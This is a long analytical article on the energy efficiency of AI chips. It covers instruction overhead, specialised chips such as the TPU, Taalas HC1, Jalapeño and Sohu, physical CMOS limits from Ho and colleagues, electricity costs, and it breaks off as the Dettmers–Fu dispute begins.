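Removing instructions would improve efficiency by a factor of at most 1 + I ÷ (n × a), where I is the energy overhead of an instruction, n is the number of operations it performs and a is the energy of each operation. For FP16 arithmetic with one operation per instruction, the maximum is 1 + 70 ÷ 1.5, or about 48.

For decades, few buyers had much reason to care about the gap between programmable and specialised chips, because general-purpose processors improved so quickly. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, reports that they improved 1.4 times a year for over 40 years. At that rate, an ordinary processor caught up with a tenfold lead in about seven years, often before a specialised chip had paid for itself. Part of the improvement came from elaborate scheduling, which took processors from 4 to 10 clock cycles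 per instruction to more than 4 instructions per cycle. Horowitz argued that power had since become the main obstacle to faster computing, and that further progress would need specialised hardware.

### Closing a 500-fold gap

In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (2011), Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues turned a general processor into a specialised one step by step to measure how much extra energy generality requires. Their task was H.264 video encoding, which saves space by matching each 16 × 16 block of pixels to a similar block in an earlier frame and storing only the difference. They started with a simulated four-processor chip that used 500 times as much energy as an ASIC doing the same job.

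Each instruction on this chip took about 140 picojoules, while the 8-bit to 16-bit operations that video needs take only a few tenths of a picojoule. Eliminating instruction fetching would have improved efficiency by less than a third, and eliminating everything except the arithmetic units would have improved it by a factor of 20. Even then a gap would have remained, since the arithmetic units themselves used far more energy than such small operations need, probably because their designers had made them for wider numbers and many kinds of operation.

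| Version of the chip | Energy compared with the ASIC | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors | 500 times | 1 |
| Wide and combined instructions | 50 times | 10 |
| Custom units for each part of the task | 3 times | about 160 |

The tenfold gain came from techniques that ordinary processors and graphics chips also use. One instruction handled 8 to 18 pixels at once, the processor issued two or three operations per cycle, and new instructions combined common sequences such as a shift followed by an addition. Combining sequences saved less than a factor of two. Even with all three techniques, overhead used about 90% of the energy.

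The researchers then built hardware around the algorithm. The search for matching blocks compares pixels by subtracting them and adding up the differences, so they made a 16 × 16 grid that performs 256 of these comparisons in one cycle. Registers beside the grid can shift the whole picture by one pixel in any direction, which lets the search try the next position without reloading the picture. The search became 200 to 300 times as fast and as energy-efficient as it was originally. A later stage estimates values at positions between pixels, using six neighbouring pixels for each estimate. There, a six-place queue that takes in one new pixel at a time replaced most of the register traffic, and the instruction cache's energy use fell by a factor of 54.

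The last stage, which packs the results into as few bits as possible, benefited little from wide instructions because each step depends on the one before. It originally used only 1.7% of the energy, but leaving it unchanged would have limited the total gain to a factor of about 59 (100 ÷ 1.7). The researchers therefore redesigned it too and cut its energy by a factor of 8.

Hameed and colleagues concede that some readers might call the result an ASIC inside a processor. That description seems fair because, although the chip remained programmable, every part of the task needed two or three custom units that would not help run a spreadsheet.

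Their result also has two exceptions that matter for AI. First, it depends on the arithmetic using little energy. Floating-point operations take about ten times as much energy as the small whole-number operations in video, and Hameed and colleagues estimate that a machine with ten floating-point units working side by side would already be close to the best possible efficiency. Second, customising the arithmetic doesn't help much when most of the energy goes on memory.

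### How much software can recover on the same chip

Tuning a program can recover part of the loss without new hardware. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core Intel server. They began with three nested loops in Python, a popular but slow language, and ended with code that ran about 60,000 times faster.

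An earlier lecture on the same problem, Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, gives timings for most of the steps:

| Version | Seconds | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3 | 385 |
| All 18 cores | 3.0 | 18 | 6,921 |
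| Matrix divided into small squares | 1.7 | 1.7 | about 12,000 |

Only the moves to Java and C removed interpretation. Python's interpreter must decode instructions repeatedly, as an interpreting emulator does. Java compiles the busiest parts of a program while it runs, and C compiles everything beforehand. The two moves together account for a factor of 18 in the lecture and about 47 in the 2020 paper, leaving a factor of more than 1,000 for everything else.

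Most of the remaining steps made better use of the hardware. Changing the order of the loops leaves the arithmetic the same, but the worst order took 17 times as long as the best. The server stores matrices row by row and fetches memory in chunks of 64 bytes, enough for eight FP64 numbers. A loop that moves along a row uses all eight, while one that moves down a column uses one and then jumps 4,096 places, so it usually has to fetch another chunk.

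Dividing the matrix into squares reduces memory traffic in another way. Computing 4,096 entries of the answer takes 16.8 million memory accesses if they form one complete row, but about 528,000 if they form a 64 × 64 square, because each number the processor loads for the square contributes to 64 entries.

In the 2020 paper, the final gains came from vector instructions, which multiply several numbers at once. The program ran 3.5 times faster when the compiler generated these instructions, and a further 2.7 times faster when they were written by hand. Hameed and colleagues got their first tenfold gain by sharing overhead in the same way, but in this case Intel had already built the hardware into the chip and Python was not using it.

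The finished program reached about 40% of the server's peak speed, compared with less than 0.001% for the Python version. Without a better algorithm, further tuning could make it at most 2.5 times faster. The energy saving was smaller than the speed-up, since 18 busy cores draw more power than one. Matrix multiplication is unusually easy to tune, and Leiserson and colleagues expect gains from software and specialised hardware to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

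### Google's first AI chip

Google began using its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 2015, and Norman Jouppi and colleagues described it in a 2017 paper. The chip's core was a 256 × 256 grid of multipliers for 8-bit numbers. The grid held a neural network's weights (the numbers that training sets) in place while data flowed across it, so each input was used in 256 multiplications. One instruction could start many thousands of operations. Google found that the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as the Intel processor and Nvidia graphics chip then in its data centres, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule.

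Those ratios are out of date, because the Nvidia chip in the comparison, the K80, had neither matrix units nor fast 8-bit arithmetic. In 2017 Nvidia introduced units that each multiply 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications with their additions. By Horowitz's figures, an instruction for 64 operations uses 70 picojoules on overhead and 96 picojoules on arithmetic, so removing the overhead would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.7. At 1,024 operations per instruction, the factor falls to 1.05. These numbers are rough, because a graphics chip's overhead differs from a general processor's, and they leave out the energy used to move data. Even so, they are a good reason not to expect another 500-fold gain from removing the instructions from an AI chip.

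### A language model built into a chip

Most of the remaining savings are in data movement. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights the model uses. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Nvidia's H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second from its memory, so it can generate at most 300 tokens a second for a single user, however fast it does arithmetic.

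Taalas, a startup in Toronto, avoids this traffic by building the weights into the transistors. Its HC1 chip runs Llama 3.1 8B and, according to the company, produces more than 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Journalists who tried the public demonstration saw almost 16,000 (heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*) and about 15,000 to 16,000 (CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator*, 2026). For the same model, heise online gives Nvidia's own figure of about 230 for the H200. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 1,936 on hardware from Cerebras, the fastest of the rivals it tested. The HC1 is therefore about 8 times as fast as the Cerebras hardware and 70 times as fast as the H200.

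The energy saving is much less certain. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that Taalas claimed 73 times the H200's speed at a tenth of the power, which would mean 730 times less energy per token. But a data centre rarely runs a graphics chip for one user. The chip can read a weight once and use it for many users' requests, which spreads the energy used by that read across all of them.

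OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) suggests how much difference this makes. On one model, Nvidia's GB200 processed 427 tokens a second per kilowatt when it served each user as fast as possible, and about 45,000 when it served as many users at once as was efficient. If the H200 improved by a similar factor, roughly 105, Taalas's advantage would shrink from 730 times to about 7. This estimate is crude because OpenAI's figures are for a different model and a different Nvidia chip, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

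Some of the remaining advantage comes from using fewer bits per number. The HC1 stores most weights in 3 bits, which Taalas admits reduces the quality of the answers. Other chips can also save energy by using fewer bits. At launch, heise online noted that no third party had published measurements.

The HC1 also cannot run any model except Llama 3.1 8B, although users can adjust its behaviour with a small set of added weights. Llama 3.1 8B dates from mid-2024 and is tiny by current standards. Kimi K2.5, an open model from China, has a trillion parameters (roughly, weights). At 8 billion parameters per chip, it would need 125 chips the size of the HC1. Larger chips are not an easy alternative, because the HC1 is already about as large as a single chip can be. Taalas's next chip, the HC2, is for models of about 20 billion parameters, so Kimi K2.5 would need about 50 of them. Kimi K2.5 uses only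 a few per cent of its parameters for any one token, so most of the silicon would be idle at any moment.

In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, whose chips it wants to run alongside its own graphics chips. In November it was still unclear how the two kinds of chip would fit together, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026).

### A specialised chip against current GPUs

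Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is less specialised. It is designed for inference, which means running finished models rather than training them, but it is programmable and can run many different models. OpenAI's engineers showed visitors the video game Doom running on it.

OpenAI reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 when each system runs at its highest throughput. Shan, Xie and Nanos watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers (*OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026). They consider the comparison somewhat unfair because Jalapeño uses a newer generation of memory, and they prefer to compare it with Nvidia's Rubin. Jalapeño also does better than Rubin, although Rubin's software was still immature.

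The two chips' peak arithmetic is a cleaner test of specialisation, because Nvidia and OpenAI use the same manufacturing process. The revised version of Jalapeño performs 13.4 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations a second at 700 watts, or 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/J. One of Rubin's two large pieces of silicon performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at between 900 and 1,150 watts, or 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/J. Designing a chip from scratch for inference alone therefore improved peak efficiency by about a quarter at most.

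Jalapeño's advantage is far larger when users want very fast answers. At the GB200's highest speed per user, Jalapeño processes 54 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB200. Shan and colleagues attribute this kind of advantage to shorter delays in starting tasks, synchronising cores and reaching memory. In the identity, these shorter delays mainly raise utilisation, which a better general chip could also do.

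### The hardware lottery

A specialised chip loses its advantage if the algorithm it was designed for falls out of use. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the hardware and software of their time, not because they are better. Neural networks are one of her examples. Researchers had the main method for training them by the 1980s, but large networks became practical only when graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to suit them. Specialisation makes this problem worse, because a new idea must then compete on unsuitable hardware against an old one with its own chips.

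In 2024 the startup Etched announced Sohu, a chip with the transformer, the design behind current language models, built into it. According to the announcement, *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*, Sohu cannot run the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2, the systems that choose advertisements on Instagram, or several older kinds of neural network. By the company's own figures, Sohu would be ten times faster and cheaper than Nvidia's next generation. Investors are still interested, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips*, reports that the company is worth $10.3 billion.

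Google's TPU shows how a specialised design can remain useful when algorithms change. When Google described the chip in 2017, three older kinds of neural network made up about 95% of its inference work. Google researchers published the transformer the same year, and it later replaced those networks in much of that work. The TPU line continued because Google had specialised in matrix multiplication, which transformers also need, whereas a chip with one of the older networks built into it would have become useless.

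Shan and colleagues point out that even specialised matrix-multiplication chips with very large multiplier grids, including Google's and Etched's, can lose efficiency on matrices that don't fill the grid evenly. A 256-column grid, for example, needs two passes for a 300-column matrix, which leaves 212 of the 512 column slots unused.

Algorithms also improve while remaining the same kind of algorithm. Suppose a hard-wired chip uses 7 times less energy than a programmable one, and better models cut the computation needed for the same quality of answer by a factor of 3 each year. By switching to the better models, the programmable chip catches up in less than two years. Taalas plans to deal with this by replacing its chips quickly. Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, and the company says it can have a new design ready for manufacture in about two months.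 That might work for a service that needs the same small model for a year or more, but it is less likely to work for the most capable models, which their owners replace every few months.

The software side of Hooker's argument may be weakening. An unusual chip used to need years of work by specialists before it ran anything well, which was a strong reason to stay with Nvidia. OpenAI reports that within two months its engineers, with AI writing much of the code, got three models running fast on Jalapeño that had not been in the chip's production plan. For some parts of one model, the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. If that holds for other chips, researchers with an unfashionable algorithm will find it much easier to try it on the hardware that suits it best, though someone will still have to pay for that hardware.

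## How far silicon chips are from their energy limit

Removing the instructions from an AI chip would save little energy, so most further gains in FLOP/J have to come from transistors, wires and memory that use less energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS can reach at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of five either way. The 200-fold margin over the H100 is based on this estimate.

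They count two uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation. Each switch also charges one wire. L is the wire's average length, C is its capacitance per metre (the charge needed to raise the voltage of one metre of wire by one volt), and V is the supply voltage. Dividing one by the total energy per operation in joules gives FLOP/J.

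### Switching a transistor

A transistor holds a bit in place with an energy barrier of height E, but random thermal motion can carry the bit over it. The chance of this at any moment is roughly e^(−E/kT). If E is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half and the bit stores no information. Ho and colleagues therefore raise this minimum by one to two orders of magnitude for reliability and, after comparing other estimates, let Q range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

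The bottom of that range looks too low. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock ticks a second, so in a year its transistors have about 4.6 × 10²⁷ chances to flip by accident. Limiting these errors to one a year requires an energy barrier of about 64 kT, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. At 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is 7 kT, each transistor would fail about once in 1,400 ticks, and the chip would need constant error correction, which also uses energy.

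The estimate of N starts from an efficient circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers by the schoolbook method. The circuit has 16 AND gates, one for each pair of digits, and 12 small adders to sum the results. Together these use 368 transistors, rounded down to 300 because a designer can usually merge a few. Only about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in a typical tick, so the minimum is 30.

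Real chips carry a lot of other circuitry. If all of the H100's transistors worked on FP16 arithmetic, there would be 148,000 for each operation. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of the chip is used for this arithmetic, which leaves about 49,000 transistors per operation, compared with about 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier. They take this tenfold overhead as the pessimistic case and set the maximum for N at 3,000.

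Multiplying the extremes gives between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J for switching alone.

### Charging a wire

A CMOS circuit writes a 1 by connecting a wire to the power supply and a 0 by connecting it to ground. Charging the wire draws C × L × V² of energy from the supply, where C is the wire's capacitance per unit length, L is its length, and V is the supply voltage. Half of that energy becomes heat during charging, and the other half is stored on the wire until the circuit discharges it, when it also becomes heat.

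Wire capacitance has hardly changed in decades. It was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre in both 2007 and 2022, and the industry's roadmap projects no improvement for another 15 years. Thinner wires have less capacitance, but their resistance rises faster than their capacitance falls, so signals slow down. Better insulation could reduce capacitance by a factor of about four at most, since silicon dioxide, the usual insulator, has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has 1. Ho and colleagues generously allow for a tenfold improvement.

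The paper calculates the length of today's wires from the H100's power. The chip uses 700 watts ÷ 1.83 gigahertz, or 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ joules, per tick. At 1 volt, dividing this energy by the capacitance per unit length and by 8 × 10¹⁰ transistors gives 24 nanometres of wire per transistor. (The paper prints 8 × 10¹¹ transistors, but its answer of 24 requires the correct count, 8 × 10¹⁰.) If only a tenth of the transistors switch in each tick, each wire is ten times as long, 240 nanometres. This assumes that wires use all the chip's power. Assuming they use half the power at 0.7 volts, which is more realistic, gives almost the same length.

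The 240-nanometre value of L is five times the spacing of transistor gates in current chips, which is 48 nanometres. (The "3-nanometre" in the name of a manufacturing process does not refer to any such distance.) Ho and colleagues keep the factor of five and assume L can fall to between 12.5 and 190 nanometres. The 190-nanometre figure follows the industry roadmap, in which the spacing shrinks only to 38 nanometres by 2037. The 12.5-nanometre figure assumes a gate 0.5 nanometres wide, about the size of the smallest repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

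That is hard to believe for a working silicon chip. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin cites an estimate that heat would randomly switch gates on and off if they were shorter than 4 to 5 nanometres. By the same proportions, the wires would be at least 100 nanometres long.

Voltage matters most because energy depends on its square, so going from 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy used by the wires by a factor of 12. In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but its "on" current is then only about four times its "off" current, which is too small a difference for complicated logic. Ho and colleagues choose a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Markov puts the minimum at about 0.2 volts, which simple circuits have already reached.

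With all four ranges, the wires alone allow between 2.4 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues' table has a narrower range, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸, because its values were calculated by multiplying by V instead of V². The mistake probably did not affect the final estimate, because the published figure is 4.7 × 10¹⁵, and a rough calculation from the same ranges gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ with V² and about half that with V.

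### Why leakage drops out

Transistors also leak a little current when they are not switching. Older, flat transistors leaked about 10 nanoamps each. At that rate, 80 billion transistors at 0.65 volts would use 520 watts, most of an H100's power budget. In the early 2000s the industry expected leakage to become the main use of power within the decade.

Manufacturers avoided this with the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin so that the gate can wrap around it and shut it off properly. Together, 80 billion FinFETs leak about 0.01 watts. A chip at the ceiling, working as fast as an H100, would use about 0.2 watts on switching and wires, so even today's leakage, which Ho and colleagues leave out, would add only 5%.

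Leaving out leakage is safe only if the voltage stays fairly high. A transistor that runs on a lower supply voltage also has to switch on at a lower voltage, and each 60-millivolt drop in that threshold multiplies the leakage by at least ten. A drop of 120 millivolts would raise leakage from 0.01 watts to 1 watt, five times the power of everything else. Other researchers found that, because of this effect, several circuits used the least total energy at around 0.2 volts. Omitting leakage is therefore hard to justify at the low end of the voltage range.

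### From ranges to one number

Ho and colleagues combine the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for each quantity, calculate the result, and repeat this many times. They draw the values on a logarithmic scale, so N is as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000. Some quantities may be correlated, such as capacitance and wire length. Since nobody knows how strongly or in which direction, they try many possible correlations, which widens the spread of results.

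The middle of every range gives the following energies:

- Switching: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 = 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules
- Wires: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ × 300 × 0.06 = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

Switching and wires together use 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per FLOP, or 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. The simulation's geometric mean is only half that efficiency because the two energies add, so a draw with low switching energy still has a high total if its wire energy is high.

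The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so about two thirds of the draws should lie between 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J. This spread comes from ranges that three people judged reasonable, not from a measured error.

The optimistic ends of three of those ranges look doubtful. Raising the minimum switching energy to 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the minimum voltage to 0.2 volts and the minimum wire length to 100 nanometres lowers the mid-range result from 9.3 × 10¹⁵ to 2.1 × 10¹⁵. The true ceiling is therefore probably below Ho and colleagues' figure, though the lower result, which differs by a factor of 4.4, is still within their spread.

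### Why Landauer's bound is so much higher

If an operation erased 30 bits, one for each transistor in the leanest multiplier, Landauer's bound would allow 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is about 2,500 times the CMOS ceiling. The gap splits into four factors:

| Reason | Factor |
|---|---|
| A bit needs a barrier well above kT ln 2 to survive heat, and CMOS turns all of that energy into heat | 60 |
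| Control circuits and other overhead switch more transistors than the multiplication needs | 10 |
| Wires use about as much energy as the transistors | 2 |
| Bad draws outweigh good ones in the average | 2 |

Only the first factor has much to do with erasing information. The barrier must be tall, but no physical law requires the circuit to dissipate the barrier's energy at every switch, and reversible logic tries to avoid that loss. The wires' energy depends on kT only through the lowest workable voltage. Charging one of today's 240-nanometre wires to 0.7 volts takes 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 8,000 times kT ln 2.

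### How much room is left

The H100 has no FP4 mode, so Ho and colleagues convert their ceiling from FP4 to FP16 to compare the two. They take energy to grow with the square of the number of bits, so they divide by 16 and get 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Given the spread of the estimate, that factor could be anything from about 40 to 1,000.

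The remaining room for improvement, a factor of 207, is 7.7 doublings in operations per joule. Operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and about every 2.7 years after that. At the slower rate, 7.7 doublings would take 21 years, until about 2044. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a faster trend for leading AI chips, a doubling every two years, which would use up the room around 2039.

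Chips have changed since the H100. Dividing published peak speed by maximum power gives these efficiencies, in trillions of operations per joule:

| Chip | Maximum power | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.9 | none |
| Blackwell (2024) | 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800–2,300 W | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |

The speeds come from NVIDIA, except Blackwell's 16-bit speed, which comes from SemiAnalysis. Rubin has two power settings (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). It probably cannot hold its full speed at the lower one, so its true efficiency is likely to be below the top of each range. The figures also cover only the chip itself. NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip. At that power, FP4 efficiency falls to 14 trillion.

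The ceiling is 240 to 310 times Rubin's efficiency when calculated in FP4, but 130 to 170 times when calculated in 16-bit arithmetic. These ranges cannot both be right, and the FP4 range is higher than the factor of 207 that Ho and colleagues found for a chip four years older. The discrepancy comes from an error in the conversion between formats.

### Does energy fall with the square of precision?

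On Blackwell, an FP4 operation uses a quarter of the energy of a 16-bit one. Each halving of the number of bits doubles the speed, as one would expect if energy fell in proportion to the number of bits. If energy fell with the square of the number of bits, an FP4 operation would use a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one.

The likely reason is that only the multiplier's energy falls with the square of the number of bits. Halving the bits in a number halves the wires needed to carry it and the memory needed to store it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic in an FP16 operation takes about 150 femtojoules, while an H100 at full speed uses about 700 femtojoules per operation. If the energy for arithmetic falls with the square and the other 550 femtojoules fall in proportion to the number of bits, an FP4 operation takes 150 ÷ 16 + 550 ÷ 4 ≈ 147 femtojoules. This is 4.8 times less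 than FP16, which is close to Blackwell's factor of 4.

Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but only twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8. The 4.4 seems to fit the square better, but it mostly reflects a design choice. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia doubled the width of the matrix units for FP8 and FP4 and left the 16-bit width alone. Peak speeds are also an imperfect test, because a chip may draw less than its maximum power in a format that uses less of its circuitry. Measurements of power in each format would settle whether Rubin fits the square.

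If energy falls only in proportion to the number of bits, the H100's 16-bit efficiency could improve by a factor of about 830 instead of 207. Energy may scale more closely with the square of the number of bits near the ceiling, since Ho and colleagues assume a chip that does little except arithmetic. The FP4 comparison doesn't depend on how energy scales with bits, so the best estimate of Rubin's distance from their ceiling is a factor of 240 to 310. With the more cautious minimums for voltage, switching energy and wire length, the factor would be about 55 to 70.

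The choice of number format also changes how fast chips appear to be improving. At 40% a year, efficiency should have risen by a factor of 3.8 between the H100 and Rubin. It rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.4 in FP8, which is not far behind, but by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6 in 16-bit arithmetic. The small 16-bit gain helps to explain why some researchers think AI chips have almost stopped improving.

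### What the estimate leaves out

Ho and colleagues measure wires inside the arithmetic units but leave out main memory, the largest omission within ordinary CMOS. Reading one bit from memory takes about 5 picojoules. At the ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, fetching one 4-bit number would therefore use as much energy as 94,000 operations on it. A chip would have to reuse every number about 100,000 times before arithmetic used more energy than memory, so no real workload will come near the ceiling unless memory improves.

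The estimate also excludes several technologies, each of which would change a different part of the formula. Reversible logic would recover much of the energy in both terms. Analogue circuits represent a number by a continuous quantity such as a current, so a single component can do a multiplication that takes a digital circuit dozens of switches. Markov doubts that analogue circuits can stay accurate at large scale or over long calculations. In-memory computing does arithmetic where the data is stored, which shortens L. Optical links send a pulse of light instead of charging a wire. They suit long connections better than short ones because, as Constantin points out, a channel for light can't be much narrower than the light's wavelength. That wavelength is hundreds of nanometres, which is longer than the average wire in the H100.

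An earlier estimate shows how such limits can become outdated. In 2005 the computer scientist Michael Frank estimated that the technology of the time could do at most about 10 billion FP64 operations per joule. By NVIDIA's figures, the H100's generation does 67 trillion a second at 700 watts, or 96 billion per joule. Frank's forecast may have been right for 2005 technology, but he gave no range of uncertainty, so, as Ho and colleagues complain, it is hard to tell whether later chips contradict it.

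### Loose limits and tight ones

Markov calls a limit tight if it restricts improvements to computers and loose if it is too far off to matter. Most limits that follow from physics alone are loose. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could continue for another 150 or 600 years according to two calculations based on such limits. The industry's roadmap at the time projected 10 to 20 more years. Landauer's bound is also loose, since no chip is within a factor of a thousand of it.

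Chipmakers have run into limits on transistor size several times, each time in a different place. By the 22-nanometre generation, the insulating layer under the gate was about half a nanometre thick, or only a few atoms, so current leaked through it and a few missing atoms could change how a transistor behaved. This limit looked final because atoms cannot be made smaller, but the FinFET got round it with a thicker insulating layer wrapped around a fin, and transistors kept shrinking. The spacing of atoms still sets a fixed limit, which Markov estimates at about one device per nanometre. With gates 48 nanometres apart, chips are still far from that limit.

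Heat removal is tighter, and it ties a chip's speed to its efficiency:

operations per second per mm² = heat removed per second per mm² × FLOP/J

For about three decades, the power each transistor used fell in proportion to its area, so a chip full of smaller transistors ran no hotter. This stopped around 2004, when voltages could no longer fall along with size. Forecasters then expected that 99% of a chip would soon have to stay switched off at any moment to keep it from overheating, an effect known as dark silicon. AI chips have avoided the worst of this, partly because engineers found ways to remove more heat. The H100 produces about 0.9 watts per square millimetre of silicon. Rubin, at full power, produces roughly 1.4, and Nvidia cools it with liquid and a layer of liquid metal under the cold plate. Power per square millimetre has thus risen by only about 60% in four years, so most of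 any future gain in speed per square millimetre will have to come from higher FLOP/J.

Stacking chips makes cooling harder, because the heat from every layer has to leave through the same surface. Hot memory loses its data sooner and needs refreshing more often, which makes it hotter still. In 2023, Constantin thought that memory stacks might not go beyond 12 layers. Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 version of Blackwell, uses 12 layers, according to NVIDIA. Engineers nevertheless raised memory speed from 3.35 terabytes a second on the H100 to 19.2 on Rubin, largely with more stacks, wider connections and faster signals.

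Signal speed is the only one of these limits that no technology can change. Light travels 16 centimetres in one tick of an H100, several times the width of the chip, but signals in thin wires are far slower. Markov notes that a signal can no longer cross a whole chip in one tick, and that 50 to 80% of the gates in fast chips of the time only boosted signals.

The speed of light also limits how much extra processors can speed up a job. In t steps, a signal can reach at most about t² processors on a flat surface, or t³ in a solid block. Each can do at most t steps of work, so the total work is at most about t³ or t⁴. A job that takes one processor T steps therefore takes at least about T^(1/3) steps on a flat machine and T^(1/4) in a solid one, however many processors the machine has. For a trillion-step job, the minimum is about 10,000 steps on a flat machine and 1,000 in a solid one.

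Markov considers this one of the few reasonably tight limits, but it is tight only for jobs that need an answer within microseconds, not for training an AI model. GPT-4 took on the order of 10²⁵ operations to train. The cube root of that is about 2 × 10⁸ steps, which would take about a tenth of a second at the H100's clock speed. Training takes months because nobody can afford a machine big enough for the speed of light to limit how fast it finishes.

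### Electricity as a floor under the price of computing

An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023. The electricity to run it at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity is still a small part of the total cost for newer chips. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates that owning and running a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour. At 2,500 watts and the same electricity price, electricity accounts for 25 cents of that, or 7%.

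Even if H100s were free, the electricity to run them would cost about one eleventh of what computing on them costs now. At a fixed electricity price, only more efficient chips could lower that cost further, by up to a factor of 207. Together, these reductions put the lowest possible price of 16-bit computing on CMOS at about 1/2,200 of its current price on an H100, assuming electricity stays at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ho and colleagues conclude that this limit could eventually make the largest AI training runs infeasible.

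The energy limit will not matter much for some time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, only slightly faster than energy efficiency, which is improving by 40% a year. If both trends continued, electricity's share of the cost of computing would rise from a tenth to about a fifth in 16 years. If efficiency then reached its limit while hardware kept getting cheaper, electricity would be more than half of the cost within about four years. This could happen sooner if sellers' profits, which make up much of a chip's price, shrank. Ho and colleagues believe that the cost of powering AI chips is already becoming comparable to the cost of making them.

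Buyers can also save energy by spreading the same work over more chips and running each one more slowly. A slower chip can use a lower voltage and so less energy per operation, and Markov cites circuits that might save a factor of a hundred this way. This makes sense only if chips are cheap compared with power. Some buyers already do it on a small scale: Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI laboratories have chosen to run their earlier Nvidia chips below full power. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, the higher power setting makes a rack draw 20% more power but speeds it up by well under 20%.

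## Whether AI chips can still improve: the dispute between Dettmers and Fu

Silicon chips may still become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100, but they could stop improving long before they reach that limit. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks they already have. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that AI chips reached their best performance per cost around 2018, that later gains came from one-off features, and that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". Scaling means improving models by training them with more computation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do whatever people can.

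A week later Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu thinks programs leave most of the arithmetic capacity of existing chips unused, and that the models of 2025 showed little of what that year's chips could do because developers had trained them on older ones.

Dettmers knows the hardware well. He became known for methods for running models with 4-bit numbers, and he says that Nvidia built his findings about number formats into Blackwell. He also considers AI useful, and later disclosed that an AI model had turned his dictation into more than 95% of the essay's text.

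### Why chips might have peaked

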